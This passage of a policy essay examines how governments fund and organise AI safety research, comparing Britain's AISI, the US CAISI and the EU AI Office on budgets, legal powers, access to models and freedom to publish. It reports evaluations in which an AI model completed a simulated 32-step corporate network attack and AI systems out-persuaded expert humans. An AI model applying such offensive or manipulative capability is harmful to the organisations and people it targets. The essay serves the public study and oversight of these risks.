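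The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of scientific quality, so careless methods can't easily explain the difference. A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by funding only trials it expects to succeed. Peer reviewers who check the methods of a single study would probably miss this.

These trials usually tested the sponsor's own product. The nearest equivalent in AI is when a company pays an auditor to examine its model, or a vendor pays for a bias audit of its hiring software. The Alignment Project, by contrast, pools money from more than a dozen backers, and a government institute runs the selection, so the figure of 1.27 does not apply to its grants.

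The more relevant danger is that companies influence which questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018), a review of 36 studies, found that company money tends to steer research towards things companies can sell. The tobacco industry went further and for decades funded respectable science on other causes of disease. Many of those studies were sound, but they drew attention away from smoking.

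Nvidia's gift shows how this could happen in AI without anyone behaving badly. In 2025, Nvidia publicly argued against building kill switches or back doors into its chips. Some proposals for checking large training runs depend on chips that report or limit their own use. A university group that relies on Nvidia for most of its computing power might avoid studying these proposals, even if Nvidia never mentioned them.

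There is less direct evidence from AI research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) looked at computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding was known had received money from large technology companies. This does not show whether the money changed their findings.

For a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns both, let outside academics design experiments on its users. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics could study only what Meta made possible. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't think it should be a model for later projects.

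Other researchers pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its news feed to reduce misinformation during part of the study, which could have affected a comparison between the usual feed and one sorted by time. An AI company can likewise change a model or its filters while outside researchers are testing it. The researchers need a fixed version and a record of any changes, and a regulator is better placed than a university to insist on both.

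### Safeguards in use

The programmes already protect their independence in several ways:

- Selection stays with a public body. The NSF excluded Amazon from choosing grants, and OpenAI says it had no influence over the Alignment Project's process.
- Funders pool their money, so no single company pays for everything.
- An intermediary handles some of the money. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer OpenAI's gift.
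- AISI staff who help to write a proposal don't judge it.
- Researchers keep ownership of their results, and the Alignment Project has a licence to use them.
- Papers name their funders, as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* does.

The most serious gap is the right to publish. AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the project type and funding source. Venture capital may come with extra limits on sensitive or commercial information. Secrecy is reasonable in some cases, such as when a team finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon, but a company should never be able to delay a paper because it is embarrassing. A contract could let funders object only on listed grounds, such as security, and give an independent person 30 days to decide.

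AI funders could cheaply copy another safeguard from medicine, where researchers register a clinical trial before it starts and state what they will measure. Outsiders can then notice if an unwelcome result is never reported. If AI funders required the same for tests of commercial models, a regulator could look up the tests registered for a product and ask about any whose results were missing.

Governments could also make company co-funding more like a tax, with companies paying a fixed sum for five years that they could not withdraw or direct to a particular purpose. Grantees would then have much less to fear from criticising a sponsor. Companies can stop voluntary gifts at any time, so a fund that depends on them has a reason to avoid annoying its donors, even if the donors never ask for anything.

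## State institutes that do the research themselves

A government that employs its own scientists can ask them to test a new model next week, without waiting for somebody to propose the right project. It can also pay them without company donations.

AISI and CAISI study and test advanced AI models, but only as advisers. The European Union gave this work to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office can get scientific help from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service.

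### Three institutes compared

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI has about $15 million this year, and Britain's AISI has more than three times as many staff and almost six times as much money. That implies an AISI budget of nearly $90 million a year.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office with the JRC (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | None over companies | None over companies | Can demand information, order fixes and fine developers of general-purpose models |
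| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can require access, including to source code |
| Budget | Nearly $90 million a year, before the pledge of October 2026 | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan | Comes out of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small team | More than 125 in the AI Office, plus JRC scientists |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes research and test results, but may withhold sensitive details | Reportedly stopped from publishing model assessments in June 2026 | JRC publishes research, but the AI Act protects companies' confidential information |
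| Link to a regulator | Informal, through advice and shared work | Informal, although its parent department controls exports | The AI Office is the regulator |

If a developer refuses the AI Office access to a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026, so there is little record to judge it by. (The EU's delay of the high-risk duties doesn't affect it.)

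The JRC has more experience working for an enforcer. Since 2023, its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency has helped the Commission apply the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by examining how the platforms' recommendation systems work. JRC researchers also studied when a modified AI model should count as a new one, which the Commission had to decide for its 2025 guidelines to developers. The AI Office also buys research. In 2025, it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help assessing risks such as cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

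Some other governments share the work with universities and other organisations. Canada's institute has C$50 million over five years and divides its research between the government's National Research Council and academics working through the research organisation CIFAR. Singapore designated a centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. Japan's institute mainly coordinates the work of several ministries and agencies, and China's counterpart is an association of existing universities and laboratories.

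### Can AI out-argue an expert?

In 2026 researchers from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere ran four experiments on persuasion, having registered their plans before collecting the data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

Researchers compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a four-round online persuasion contest. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issue, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win a £1,000 bonus.

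The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing more information, faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

That explanation would be more useful to a regulator than the headline result because it suggests limiting how fast and how much a political chatbot may write. An inspector could check such a limit without seeing the model's internals. But the people who matched the AI were coached experts, so a limited AI might still beat an ordinary campaign volunteer. The limit would also make the chatbot less useful to voters who want a detailed answer. The experiments used text, so they can't show how AI would compare with a canvasser on the doorstep.

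No regulator appears to have acted on the study. It has no obvious user in Britain, where the Electoral Commission regulates campaign spending and the labelling of campaign material, but not how persuasive the arguments are. The EU is better placed to use it, because its code of practice for developers of general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. The code came out in July 2025, so the study can't have prompted it, but the AI Office could ask a developer to repeat the experiments on a new model.

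### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's other prominent study of 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, tested the model's hacking ability. AISI says it has tracked AI's cyber abilities since 2023 and made its tests harder as models improved. Many of the tests are puzzles that each need one skill. The Decoder reports that, according to AISI, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025.

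A real attack requires many steps in the right order, so AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps.

The following month AISI tested a newer version, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

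Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Six successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. This imprecision matters less than it might seem, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), if nobody notices the failures.

On a real network, somebody might try to stop the attack. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI is building harder tests with active defences. Until it has those results, the current simulations are better evidence of what a model can do to a poorly defended company than to a bank with a good security team.

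### What regulators did about the danger

Financial regulators responded quickly to the new models, though there is no evidence that AISI's test was the reason. CNA's *UK firms should take steps to limit risks from frontier AI models* reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in April of major cybersecurity risks from Mythos. On 15 May the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury told financial firms to prepare.

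The Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury's joint statement on frontier AI models describes current models as more capable, faster and cheaper than a skilled practitioner. It says firms should be able to fix large numbers of software flaws quickly, check their suppliers and recover from an attack. A footnote adds that the statement is not meant to introduce new expectations.

Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026) covers further advice in an FCA review and a Bank of England article, both from 2 September, and notes that neither introduced new rules. In November the Bank, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes the practices accompanying the warning as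 non-binding too.

Financial firms were told in the May statement to plan for AI attacks in line with operational resilience rules they already have to follow, so the statement is stronger than "non-binding" suggests. A bank that ignored it would find it hard to claim later that it hadn't known.

AISI may have influenced these warnings indirectly. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, and the May statement refers firms to the Centre for guidance. But the regulators could have reached the same view from Anthropic's own announcements. A rule or enforcement case that relied on AISI's measurements would be clearer evidence of influence, but none appears to exist.

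The US government took much stronger action. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, put export controls on Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle for influence among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. The government apparently had no reliable process for using CAISI's test results to decide when to use such drastic powers.

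### CAISI's budget

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years. The money comes from NIST's budget, which includes at least $55 million for AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

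Representative Jay Obernolte's bill H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

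Transformer's sources say the figure was lower because House rules cap what such bills may authorise, and the cap for CAISI was $20 million.

The larger sum had support from both parties. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have backed the amendment. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wanted to attract experts for temporary "tours of duty", since they can easily earn more at a company. But he didn't commit to a figure, and the administration was asking Congress for deep cuts to science elsewhere.

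Authorising $100 million in the bill would not have given CAISI any money, because an authorisation only permits spending. Congress provides the money separately, in its annual appropriations, and by the start of December 2026 it had not done so for 2027. A stopgap law that President Trump signed on 2 September keeps agencies funded at 2026 levels until 11 December. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reports that none of the 12 spending bills had become law as of 30 November. The House had passed three, and the Senate none.

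The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the Senate's 2027 bill doesn't mention CAISI. It lists $1.1 billion for NIST, compared with $1.85 billion for 2026, although the two totals may not cover the same items. If NIST's budget shrinks, more money for CAISI might have to come from NIST's other research, which includes the face recognition tests. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST mainly as a way to keep the country competitive.

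CAISI will probably gain little from the budget talks in the short term. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the talks on 20 November as deadlocked, with some Democrats pressing for another stopgap into early 2027. A stopgap would generally hold CAISI's funding at its present level, because programmes can't usually grow under one unless Congress makes an exception (Mondaq, *FY2027 Federal Funding*, 2026). If there is no deal, a shutdown could begin on 12 December.

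H.R. 9363 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They might have a better chance in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who will chair the Senate's commerce committee, is already sponsoring a separate bill to put CAISI into law.

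### CAISI's unpublished assessments

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that in June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models.

CAISI can use a secret assessment to warn a developer about a flaw or to brief officials, and publishing the details of a flaw before anyone has fixed it could help attackers. But a blanket halt on publication removes much of the benefit of public funding, because state attorneys general and foreign regulators can't use assessments they never see, and outside scientists can't find the mistakes in them.

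It also makes CAISI's performance harder to judge. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. AISI may be better at finding them, which would be unsurprising given its budget. But CAISI might have found problems that the companies didn't publish, and it can no longer publish its own account.

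### Britain's extra £120 million

In October 2026 the British government announced an "additional £120 million investment" in AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money is for testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards. The standards could help regulators most, because they can require a company to meet a standard but can do little with a research paper.

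The Treasury did not say what period the £120 million covers. If it covers three years, it adds £40 million a year to AISI's budget of roughly £67 million. If AISI can spend it all in one year, its budget for that year will almost triple. The total is about $161 million, more than the $120 million that H.R. 9363 would authorise for CAISI over six years.

The industry group techUK had asked the government for the increase, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Companies may value AISI because it finds faults before criminals do and makes customers more confident. They may also find it easier to support an institute that can't fine them.

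Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also sets aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. If the government gives it legal powers, the unit could become the first British body able to act directly on AISI's findings.

### What the new name meant for work on bias

AISI originally had a wider remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave its mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, and AISI's early plans for evaluations included biased outputs and discrimination. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, ministers said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as cyber attacks, help developing chemical or biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

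Ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), a ministerial statement, presented the new role as part of protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime. The institute would test open and closed models from anywhere and share its research with allies, according to the version in Parallel Parliament (2025).

With the change, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office lost the prospect of help from the only British public body with a large team of AI scientists and early access to the most advanced models. Both regulators kept their powers, and the change didn't weaken any law against discrimination.

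The persuasion experiments show that AISI still studies some effects on society, not only military or cyber risks. A basic test for bias would fit easily into its existing work. When AISI already has access to a new model, it could submit 10,000 medical or job enquiries twice, changing only the person's name, and tell the equality regulator about any differences in the answers. This would miss many kinds of discrimination, but the extra cost would be tiny compared with £120 million.

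The United States made a similar change, and NIST stopped seeking partners with skills in AI fairness. The EU's AI Office is now the only one of the three whose remit clearly includes discrimination, because the AI Act counts harm to fundamental rights among the possible risks of powerful models. But discrimination isn't one of the four risks that the code of practice requires every developer of such a model to assess, so fairness could easily get less attention than those risks.

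### A separate institute or a laboratory inside the regulator

A laboratory inside a regulator has a user for its research from the start. FDA scientists improved how reviewers judge software that analyzes medical scans, and reviewers then asked companies for better evidence. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) can likewise study a question while Commission officials are still writing the guidelines. An independent institute has to find out what the regulator needs and persuade it to use the results.

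A regulator's laboratory tends to study the products the regulator already oversees. When AISI began to study how well chatbots argue or attack networks, nobody had a legal duty to measure either. A separate institute can investigate a danger before Parliament has decided who should regulate it. Companies may also be more open with scientists who can't punish them for what they find.

A separate institute needs other sources of influence. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These connections help AISI's warnings reach people who can act on them, but a new prime minister could choose other advisers. CAISI shows what can happen to an institute without such connections. It also shows that the lack of a regulatory role doesn't by itself make an institute inside a ministry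 independent.

American lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of NIST. H.R. 9363 calls for a study of the idea, and some members of Congress have discussed putting CAISI in the Department of Energy, State or War. One argument for moving it is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with warning the public about a profitable product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience keeping secrets. But a move into a security department could make it even harder for CAISI to publish, and would take it further from the agencies that deal with lending or medicine.

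Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would keep CAISI in the Commerce Department but have it license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI models. CAISI would then have a practical reason to study which audit methods work. It would also have to defend its licensing decisions against companies' lawyers, which could take its best scientists away from research.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is set up differently. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits, access and support from OpenAI and Anthropic. This lets scientists use models that the state couldn't easily buy. The arrangement suits a laboratory that develops vaccines and detects outbreaks, but it would suit an inspector badly because the companies under inspection would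 be providing up to two thirds of the resources.

The FDA's record supports putting scientists inside the agency when a regulator already has a clear decision to make. But the FDA is one good example from a field with well-defined products, and the case for a separate institute is stronger where the danger is new and no agency is responsible for it.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access has produced most of the evidence so far. AISI could test Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, because Anthropic allowed it to. The companies had reason to cooperate because AISI finds flaws that they would want to fix anyway. Testing also did not have to wait years for a law to pass.

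When testing is voluntary, a company can end the arrangement, limit the time for testing or withhold the version that matters. It is most likely to do so when it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor to release a model. If one company refuses while others cooperate, the institute learns least about the company it may have most reason to worry about. A company that does cooperate is also free to ignore what the institute finds.

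Compulsory access, backed by fines, deters companies from refusing, but it doesn't guarantee useful help. An engineer who wants the test to succeed will explain an odd result and quickly fix a broken connection, whereas a company acting on legal advice may provide only what the law requires. The EU's powers are too new to show how often companies do this.

A government could combine the two by letting its institute rely on agreements in ordinary cases and giving a regulator the legal power to demand access if a company refuses. Companies would still have a reason to cooperate early, to avoid the formal procedure. H.R. 9363 wouldn't create that legal power, and AISI has none of its own. The EU has it, but its AI Office has yet to build a public record of technical findings like AISI's.

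### One central team or experts for each regulator

In February 2024 the UK government announced £10 million for AI skills at the country's roughly 90 regulators. Split equally, that would give each one about £111,000, roughly enough to employ one experienced specialist for a year. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee called the sum "clearly insufficient". In January 2025 the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended more money for regulators and said some gaps needed urgent attention.

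The new money for AISI alone is twelve times the size of that fund. It makes sense to concentrate some of the spending, because building a realistic network for AI systems to attack takes a specialised team, and 90 regulators shouldn't each build their own network. Experts are also scarce, as Kratsios told Congress, and 12 people working in one laboratory can attempt projects that they couldn't if they were spread across separate agencies.

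Obernolte made this argument for CAISI at a House hearing, where he said its evaluations were essential to "creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Under this plan, CAISI would develop the tests and an agency such as the FDA would decide which results were good enough for a medical device. The agencies would need to see the tests and have staff who understand them, so the halt to CAISI's publications and staff shortages at the agencies would both undermine the plan.

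A central team can also measure the wrong thing. When the FCA asked financial firms about using AI for cyber defence, they said its value depended less on the model than on the "harness", meaning the tools, data, controls and procedures around it. This is only what firms reported, but it fits how other software fails. AISI can test how well a model attacks or defends a simulated network, but someone who knows banking has to judge whether a particular bank's staff would notice a bad recommendation before the system acted on it.

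Testing for discrimination depends even more on local knowledge, because a model's bias varies by use and a central laboratory can't measure it once for every use. An employment regulator has to know which qualifications a job requires, and a lending regulator has to know which information predicts repayment. AISI no longer focuses on bias, so British regulators can't count on the institute even for the parts of this work that they could share.

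The government could correct some of this imbalance with a tenth of the new £120 million, which would pay for about 100 specialists for a year at £120,000 each, including employment costs. It could place them in the regulators with the most urgent AI problems and give them the right to request tests from AISI. The equality regulator could then ask for a bias test, and the FCA could ask for an attack on a network that resembles a bank's. Recruiting 100 specialists would be hard, so the government might have to start with 20 and move some of them from AISI.
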